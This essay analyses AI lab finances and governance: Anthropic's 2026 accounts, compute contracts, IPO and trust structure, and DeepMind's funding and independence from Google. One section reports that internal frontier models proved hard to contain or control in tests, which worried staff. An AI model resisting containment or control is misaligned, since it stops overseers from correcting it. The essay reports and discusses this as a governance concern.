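The biggest change since 2025 is in the cost of serving customers, known as inference. Epoch AI estimates that inference cost Anthropic 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, compared with at most about 18 cents in the first half of 2026. Part of the drop may come from differences in definition, because the same chips can be used for both training and inference, and Anthropic has to estimate the split.

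### An $80.7 billion loss with money coming in

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months.

As in OpenAI's 2025 accounts, most of the difference comes from revaluing what investors hold. Here they hold convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into ten million shares at $100 each. If the shares rise to $300, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss without having paid anyone. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears, and the other shareholders bear the loss because they own a smaller part of the company.

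Anthropic's valuation rose so fast in early 2026 that the company recorded a $72.4 billion charge for revaluing its notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion for revaluing agreements to sell further notes. Its operating loss was only $693 million. Mowshowitz points out that the notes behind the revaluation loss have in effect already converted, so he ignores that loss and calls Anthropic profitable.

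That is a little generous. Anthropic's adjusted figures show a profit of $1.6 billion for the half year, but exclude stock-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders. The rest of the positive cash flow probably came from interest on the reserves and the timing of payments. Still, the cash flow has lasted, and Sacra puts it at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

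### How much investors' money Anthropic has used

Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, including a $65 billion round in May, after raising about $30 billion in its first five years. Its June balance implies that it had roughly $17 billion left at the end of 2025, so it had used about $13 billion of outside money by then.

A fair estimate is therefore that Anthropic needed about $13 billion in outside money between its founding and the point where customers covered its costs. That is a large sum for charity, nearly three times what United Way says it raises in a year, but far less than people usually quote when they argue that donors could never pay. The figure also comes from a company that succeeded, and nobody who gave money in 2021 could have known that $13 billion would be enough.

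If $13 billion was enough, Anthropic's reasons for raising ten times as much must concern future needs, and most of those reasons come from its contracts.

### Reconciling the commitments

The October version of the prospectus left the total for future commitments blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. Forlini calculated $542–567 billion and Tully $630 billion. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, quotes an investor's figure of $637 billion, and Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion. Sorting the contracts by type explains most of the difference between these totals.

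| Type of contract | Amount | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending with Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) | $276 billion | Hardly at all, unless the supplier fails to deliver |
| Five-year leases of Google-designed chips through Broadcom | About $161 billion | It owes rent for the full term |
| Smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Depends on the contract |
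| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can give 90 days' notice |
| Further Google chip capacity, 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | An estimate that Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations |

The cloud minimums come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The figure for Nscale and Lambda comes from a leaked draft that Parekh described a week before the prospectus appeared.

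The first four rows add up to $644 billion and involve seven suppliers, matching the number of contracts Tully counts. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the October version, and using that figure makes the total $637 billion, the same as the investor's sum. Adding the further Google capacity gives $762–787 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure.

Forlini's lower range adds the same Google capacity to $417 billion of other contracts, so it must leave out at least $200 billion of the seven. Her article dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic signed its contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026.

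The November total of $895.4 billion, which Anthropic raised to $900.9 billion eight days later, covers everything it had signed, including contracts from October. Some of the increase comes from Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide the land, power and buildings while Anthropic buys or leases the chips. Forlini puts the rent under these leases at $125.2 billion over five years, though some of that may overlap with the Broadcom leases in the table.

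Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. The Microsoft contract is slightly looser, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't yet delivered. The first two rows of the table total $437 billion, so they probably make up nearly all of the $441 billion that Tully classes as non-cancelable.

The SpaceX deal is much easier to leave. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, but it can give notice on the first of two agreements in January 2027 and on the second in March. It could leave both by the end of May. SpaceX has the same right to give notice and owns a competing AI developer, so Anthropic can't be sure of keeping this capacity until the cheaper data centres open.

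Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or cancelable arrangements by September 2027. Six weeks of the SpaceX deal at the full rate would cost more than that, so the $213.8 billion can't include the deal. If the November total does include it, subtracting both the SpaceX deal and the $213.8 billion leaves about $561 billion of firm commitments.

### What the reserves are for

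Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will produce. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company loses customers to competitors if it has too little capacity and can't pay its bills if it has too much. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

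Anthropic's customers have made no promises comparable to its own computing commitments. Many pay by usage and can leave at any time. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) treats this mismatch as the main danger to Anthropic's margins. The five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue.

Cash reserves cover the years in which revenue might fall short. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Suppose that revenue stopped growing in the third quarter of 2026 and that other cash costs stayed where they were. If the later payments were spread evenly, the position would look like this:

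| $ billion a year | Year to September 2027 | October 2027 to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute due | 71 | 117 |
| Other cash costs | 18 | 18 |
| Revenue | 68 | 68 |
| Shortfall | 21 | 67 |

The $132 billion that Anthropic held at the end of September would last until about the middle of 2029, or longer if it ended the SpaceX deal and used its $14.8 billion of available credit. Without reserves, it would run short in the first year. So although Anthropic has spent little of this money, it could not responsibly have signed these contracts without it, and suppliers planning data centres around its orders would have had good reason to refuse to sign.

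This version of the capital argument is stronger than the usual one. A donor might pay for a year of research, but few donors would give $130 billion to be held in a bank as security for a computing contract. Investors will provide that money because they still own a share of it.

The money Anthropic raised may also have led it to make some of its commitments. The SpaceX deal was worth up to $45 billion when inter.capital described it around the middle of the year, and up to $120.5 billion by October. Anthropic Direct began around the end of September. The increase in the SpaceX deal and the start of Anthropic Direct both came after the $65 billion round in May. A company holding $130 billion can promise far more than one holding $17 billion, and its competitors have to bid against it for the same chips.

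### Suppliers with several roles

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell compute to Anthropic, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through their online marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude along with other cloud services. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its plans from what it orders.

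Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has since promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, nearly fourteen times as much. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit line that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

These investments are weak evidence of what ordinary investors would accept, for the same reason as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The suppliers have less formal influence than their investments might suggest. Most of them hold non-voting shares, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD so that no single supplier can dictate terms. Their influence comes from their supply contracts, because a late delivery can delay a model.

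### The listing at $83 a share

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026. It had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but increased the offering to 980 million shares and priced them at $83 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Part of the offering | Shares | At $83 each |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by Anthropic | 956,351,354 | $79.4 billion |
| Sold by existing shareholders | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion |
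| Option for the underwriting banks to buy more from Anthropic | 147,000,000 | $12.2 billion |

Anthropic therefore raised $79.4 billion before fees, and would raise $91.6 billion if the banks used their whole option. The plan also included a separate placement of $26 billion. In the flat-revenue example above, the $79.4 billion would make Anthropic's reserves last until the summer of 2030 instead of the middle of 2029. The same amount would cover about thirteen months of the compute bill.

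The sale is the best evidence so far that investors will fund a mission-controlled developer on a very large scale. Most buyers of listed shares have no chips to sell to Anthropic. They still paid more than the planned range for shares in a public benefit corporation where a trust can elect most of the board and the founders hold just over half of the general votes. But Anthropic sold only about 5% of itself, and its operations were already producing cash. We can't tell from the price whether the public would have accepted the same terms in 2023, when revenue was $41 million.

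### Whether finance will limit compute

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI used the plan to test whether a shortage of financing would soon slow the growth of compute, and found that nearly $50 billion of debt was financing it. Lenders had arranged much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

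About $35 billion of this is the debt, partly backed by Broadcom, that finances Google chips. A company created for the purpose owns the chips, and Anthropic's rent over five years repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss, up to about $29 billion. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they never have much money at risk without chips they could sell.

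The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Despite Google's backing, the debt for one of the five, Lake Mariner in New York, pays 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes to risks such as construction delays and the limits of that backing.

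Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the main limit on compute in the near term, and expects later deals to be larger and cheaper if the first ones perform well. The prediction about size has already come true. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to fund a $63 billion lease of Broadcom chips to Anthropic. But Broadcom again agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. In the first chip deal, lenders without such a promise put in only $4.5 billion and charged more. The deals are therefore strong evidence that lenders trust Broadcom and Google, but much weaker evidence that they trust Anthropic.

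A limit could then come from the large companies that build the data centres and guarantee the loans. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the big cloud companies' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the trend continues, it will reach $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building. They could do so for years, but they would become more careful about whose debts they guarantee.

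Anthropic will probably need more compute than it has already contracted for. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that this spending is quadrupling annually. At that rate, the year to September 2027 would cost about $101 billion, $30 billion more than Anthropic's contracts for that year. Unless growth slows, Anthropic will have to buy the rest, some of it at short-term prices.

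### What the frontier required

The accounts roughly separate spending on research from spending on serving customers, but they don't show how much of the research Anthropic needed to stay at the frontier and how much it did because it could afford to. Research spending also depends on rivals. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its use of compute to change if developers agreed to slow down together. Some of its spending therefore goes toward keeping pace with competitors who are spending for the same reason.

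The accounts also don't show how much of the work served the company's stated mission to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic has published one related figure, an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports.

If that week was typical and research took about $6 billion of compute in the first half of the year, safety work used about $360 million of it. A large foundation could afford that, but whether it could have bought the same work depends on how much of the work needed unreleased models and the people who had trained them, since the other 94% of the research budget went towards producing those models.

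## Anthropic's trust and founder shares: protecting a mission while raising capital

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, less than two years after it opened itself to investors. They expected to need investors too, and in 2021, when Anthropic was still raising small sums, they wrote an early version of their main safeguard into its investment documents. Because Anthropic designed its protections before raising most of its money, it is a better test of whether a mission can survive investors' terms than OpenAI, which renegotiated its protections while trying to raise money.

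### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's 2023 post *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives two reasons for building frontier models. The company argued that effective safety research requires such models, and that commercial success greatly helps pay for them. It also wanted to encourage a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety, and thought it could do so only as a technically and commercially viable company.

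The main objection is that another strong competitor speeds up the race that Anthropic considers dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but writes that its very good models are "not entirely a good thing". Anthropic's prospectus strengthens the objection. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that only wanted a dangerous model to study would not need that plan. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further, urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

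The research argument is convincing for problems that appear first in unreleased models, since outsiders cannot study those. But it covers only part of what Anthropic does, because safety work seems to take a small share of its research compute. There is little evidence on whether Anthropic influences its rivals. They have not been quick to copy its governance. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI to start companies, and neither gave a separate body the power to protect a mission against investors. OpenAI's foundation kept its control after two attorneys general intervened. These cases are weak evidence about whether rivals copy Anthropic's other practices.

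### How the trust works

Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of a public benefit corporation, so the public has no way to make them take its interests seriously. Anthropic therefore created a shareholder that gains nothing from higher profits, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It works like this:

1. The trust owns a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits.
2. That share lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Other shareholders elect the remaining three.
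3. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive, who runs the company.
4. Trustees who object to what the company is doing can replace their directors, who can then overrule or replace the chief executive.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust gained these powers gradually and has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. One of those seats requires an additional approval. Anthropic designed the trust for extreme cases, such as a choice between testing a model carefully for catastrophic risks and being first to market. It did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday business.

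Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, the trust can block important decisions, but the company's 2023 description mentions only notice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, presumes that the trust would have to act through its directors. The trust's governing agreement could settle the matter, but it was still secret in October 2026, as was a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

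The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and Anthropic (2026) states that they hold no equity in the company. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, will sit on that committee under an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

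The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation and is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is empty. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was an original trustee and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. None of the current four has made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. General judgement may be enough for choosing directors, but it is less likely to be enough for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous, because the trustees would then depend heavily on the company's own experts.

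### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic divided profits and votes among five classes of stock when it listed.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
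| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |

In the general vote, shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decide most other questions put to them. The founders control this vote however many shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the co-founders' shares make up roughly a tenth of the company.

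A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. A founder can lose a place in the group by leaving Anthropic or selling too many shares, and the Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to take it over. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust becomes more powerful as the founders leave.

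Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Anthropic also put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares, worth some $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The fund can spend money on good causes but has no vote on general company matters.

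### Who can overrule the trustees

Most changes to the trust need the consent of the trustees and of either the board or the other shareholders. But in 2023 Anthropic included a "failsafe" under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's legal designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, attributes this to the experience the company would gain with the trust and the greater need for a firm commitment as the technology grew more powerful.

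In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Harvard researchers Fried and Reiter (2026) think the trust is workable because of the failsafe. Their warning comes from Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever accepted independent directors whom it could not easily remove and who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions in market value, and in 2022 it gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the outcome they were trying to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, after which most of the directors who had tried to remove him lost their seats.

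Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that he expects Anthropic's trustees to back off if investors strongly oppose a plan. That may reassure investors, but it is much less reassuring to anyone who relies on the trust to protect the mission, because trustees who back off under strong pressure will fail to protect it when doing so would cost investors the most.

The listing seems to have changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes more generally in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. Outside shareholders who want higher profits therefore have little chance of removing the trust by themselves.

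But the founders and employees have their own money at stake. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. They may well care more about the mission than the money, but Anthropic created the trust because it did not want to rely entirely on that.

### An empty seat and a trustee who took a job

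Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. For more than four months, the board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust did not use its right to a majority while Anthropic was preparing its listing. Recruiting may simply have been slow, but a body designed for emergencies should not leave the seat that gives it a majority vacant for so long.

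One trustee has also left to work for Anthropic. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He rightly gave up his seat. But trustees who can hope for a senior job at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if they own no shares. Barring trustees from such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust would largely remove that reason.

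It is also unclear who at Anthropic makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on this. By contrast, a committee of OpenAI's foundation has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups, so that having one would not depend on a company's goodwill.

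### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 WIRED published details of a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but said that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money.

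In the memo, Amodei made the capital argument even though he disliked its conclusion. He had argued publicly that democracies should lead in AI, so taking the money was a compromise. He proposed to limit it by accepting purely financial investments that gave the investors no control. He recognised that investors could still gain influence if the company hoped they would invest again in the next round. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round that September.

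Anthropic probably did not need Gulf money to survive. It had used only about $13 billion of outside funding by the time its revenue covered its costs, and investors elsewhere offered several times that. Amodei could not have known this in mid-2025, when the company was still losing money. The memo therefore shows how much weight he gave to staying at the frontier, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic had to accept.

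### What shareholders agreed to

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term and could lower the value of Class A shares. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports examples of restraint that the company gives. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and chose not to develop image and video generators.

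The Mythos decision is the better evidence, because Anthropic had a finished product that more customers would have bought. Skipping image and video saved computing power for research and other priorities, so a company with no public mission might have done the same. Neither decision is much evidence of the trust's influence, since managers could have made both without any pressure from it.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic has a duty to balance profit with public benefit. Any such discount was too small to stop the listing. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Investors may have accepted that the mission will sometimes cost them money or concluded that it rarely will, but the price doesn't show which. Mowshowitz's reading fits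 the second explanation, since he thinks Anthropic used the prospectus to play down the sacrifices it would make.

### What a six-month pause would cost

Anthropic must pay most of the money committed in its computing contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. Payments come to $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 alone. Critics can therefore argue that, whatever its trustees believe, Anthropic has made slowing down expensive.

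Suppose Anthropic stopped all sales for six months of that year. It had about $132 billion in reserves at the end of September 2026, and Zinner estimates that the listing and a private share sale raised about $117 billion after expenses. Together, these come to about $249 billion. The table assumes that revenue would otherwise have stayed at its third-quarter level and that non-computing costs are $18 billion a year.

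| $ billion over six months | Sales continue | Sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 34 | 0 |
| Compute due | 35 | 35 |
| Other cash costs | 9 | 9 |
| Fall in reserves | 10 | 44 |
| Reserves left | 239 | 205 |

Anthropic could afford a full halt in sales, which would use less than a fifth of its reserves and leave it with more cash than it had before the listing.

The lasting damage would come from customers who did not return, since many are free to leave. Anthropic's computing bill also rises steeply after September 2027, to about $117 billion a year. If all its customers came back and revenue then stayed flat, the reserves would last until about August 2030. If only half came back, the reserves would run out about a year earlier. Under these computing commitments, Anthropic could afford a short pause, but losing market share would drain its reserves sooner. A company considering a pause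 would have to expect some loss of share unless its rivals paused too.

Cancelling contracts would help a little. Anthropic must give 90 days' notice to leave the SpaceX deal, so leaving would save money only in the second half of a six-month pause, about $9 billion at the full rate. Payments on most of the other contracts Anthropic can cancel fall due later, so cancelling those would help more in a long slowdown than in a short one.

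Milder measures would cost much less. Anthropic could withhold a new model and keep selling the old ones, or stop training and use the chips for safety research and for serving customers. Most of its compute went to research and development in the first half of 2026, so it has a lot to redirect. But it signed its contracts expecting growth, and if competitors kept improving their models, Anthropic's old ones might not bring in enough to pay for those contracts.

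Defenders can also point to the share structure. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they could not force Anthropic to sell itself or resume sales. Most listed companies have less protection. Suppliers would still have their contractual rights, including over unpaid rent, and AMD's remaining promise to buy up to $2.5 billion of shares depends on Anthropic continuing to deploy AMD's chips. A falling share price would also hurt employees, who receive much of their pay in stock.

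### Staff who doubt that the models are safe

Six days after Anthropic priced its shares, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

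The reports rely on insiders, and they describe the kind of conflict Anthropic designed the trust for. The companies deserve some credit for being willing to discuss holding back. The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release, so nobody can say how they would act or whether the founders would accept it. The staff could matter more than the trustees. At OpenAI in 2023, employees backed the chief executive against the board. Founders who wanted to overrule Anthropic's trustees would need the support of employees, many of whom now share the fears that might lead the trustees to act.

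Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development of frontier models on its own. That position is defensible, because pausing alone could let a less careful developer take the lead. If so, Anthropic's safeguards cannot produce the slowdown that some of its staff want unless other companies or governments also act.

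## Google DeepMind and xAI: laboratories paid for by a larger company

A laboratory owned by a larger company only has to persuade its owner when it needs more money, whereas Anthropic has had to persuade investors each time. Google has funded DeepMind this way since 2014, and SpaceX has owned xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, since February 2026. Neither laboratory has a separate body with known power to protect its mission, although DeepMind's founders spent years asking for one.

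### The sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Google later bought it for about £400 million, according to City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses*. Hassabis has said in interviews that he wanted to spend his time on research instead of fundraising, and that Google already had the computing power he would need. The founders had in effect accepted, before OpenAI existed, that their goal required a lot of capital, but they got it from one owner rather than many investors.

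DeepMind's founders tried to protect its mission by contract. In the year before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology on its own. According to 9to5Google, which retells an article in the magazine *1843*, an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper, that is more power over AGI than OpenAI's foundation has today. But DeepMind would not reveal the board's members, who reportedly included all three founders, and outsiders do not know who would have decided that a system counted as AGI.

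### What the British accounts reveal

DeepMind's British company must file annual accounts. The table draws on the latest available accounts, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, and on press coverage of earlier years, mainly Bloomberg News' *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*.

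| £ million | Turnover | Staff costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | 398 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 473 | About −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | — | 44 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 826 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,012 | 174 |

At the end of 2018, DeepMind owed £1.04 billion due within a year, which it could not repay from its own income. Another Google company had lent it much of the money and waived repayment in 2019. AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020) puts the cancelled loans and interest at roughly $1.5 billion, about eleven times what OpenAI received from donors.

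The profits since 2020 are weak evidence that the research pays for itself, because they depend on prices that Google companies agree with each other. Other Google companies employ DeepMind's staff and charge the British company for them. The British company then bills the group for its research at cost plus a markup. In 2024 it had costs of £1,114 million and billed £1,325 million, a markup of 19%, compared with 10% the year before.

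The accounts also leave out nearly all the compute. The British company's computing equipment has a book value of zero, and its energy use in 2024 averaged less than one megawatt, which is enough for offices. OpenAI's data centres had about 700 times as much power at the end of that year. The British company's costs other than staff fell from £565 million to £102 million in 2024, mainly because other Google companies charged it less. As a result, nobody outside Google can work out what its AI laboratory costs, whereas Anthropic had to publish its compute bill before it could list its shares.

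### The bid for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted more than the ethics board, and negotiated with Google for years for a more independent legal structure. One proposal was to give DeepMind the same structure as a nonprofit, because the founders thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021 without agreeing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Verge Today.

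The founders had little to bargain with because they had already sold the company and DeepMind needed Google's money to pay its researchers. No public evidence shows that Google used the £1 billion debt as leverage, but a laboratory that owed so much could hardly have left. Google also had a reasonable objection, since it had paid for the research for seven years and would have given up much of its right to profit from it.

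Owners sometimes grant this kind of independence, as Unilever did when it bought Ben & Jerry's. DeepMind, however, secured only the ethics agreement when Google bought it and asked for the rest later, when Google no longer needed the founders' consent.

The British company still describes its mission as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity". None of DeepMind's founders was among its two directors in 2024. The company relies for its financial security on a written assurance from Google of support for at least twelve months. This may be a formality, since Google has kept paying for more than a decade, but DeepMind has no published right to the money beyond the period the assurance covers.

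### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California, to respond faster to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, became responsible for Gemini, Google's main family of models. But the researchers stayed on separate continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

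In August 2026 Google moved control of Google DeepMind to California. Hassabis gave up daily management to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis wrote to staff that he wanted time to influence how AGI develops. No independent board had to approve the change.

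Google DeepMind was struggling at the time. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, which some employees blamed partly on low morale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google recovered quickly. In late October the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis announced Gemini 4 Carbon as "the new #1", although by mid-November the firm ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI first and second. The new management deserves little of the credit, because work on Gemini 4 must have started well before August.

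### The advantages of a rich owner

Google's first advantage is the size of its budget. It plans capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026, mostly to support AI. The Irish Times' *Google burns through $6bn in cash as AI spending climbs again* (2026) reports that in the second quarter Google spent $5.9 billion more than its business brought in. A young company with that shortfall would have to find investors, but Google could use its savings or borrow.

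Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that together, these chips can do as much computation as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, more than Google DeepMind's entire compute at the end of 2025.

A rich owner can also tolerate years of losses. DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year while it developed AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Investors who wanted a product might have stopped funding this work, though donors or a government might also have funded it.

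Even so, Google's investors will accept only so much spending. In October 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, lost $482 billion of market value in one day after reporting rising infrastructure costs and disappointing growth in search, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Parent Alphabet Bleeds $482B in Single Day as Investors Reject AI* (2026). Other shareholders can't easily force a change, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that carry about half of the votes. But a lower share price makes Alphabet's stock less attractive to the researchers the company wants to keep.

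### When the owner has other priorities

Google can earn money from AI even if a competitor outperforms Google DeepMind, because it owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing. However, Google DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. Google may still be right to rent them out, since the income helps pay for more chips. But a laboratory with its own budget would not have to compete with its rivals for its owner's hardware.

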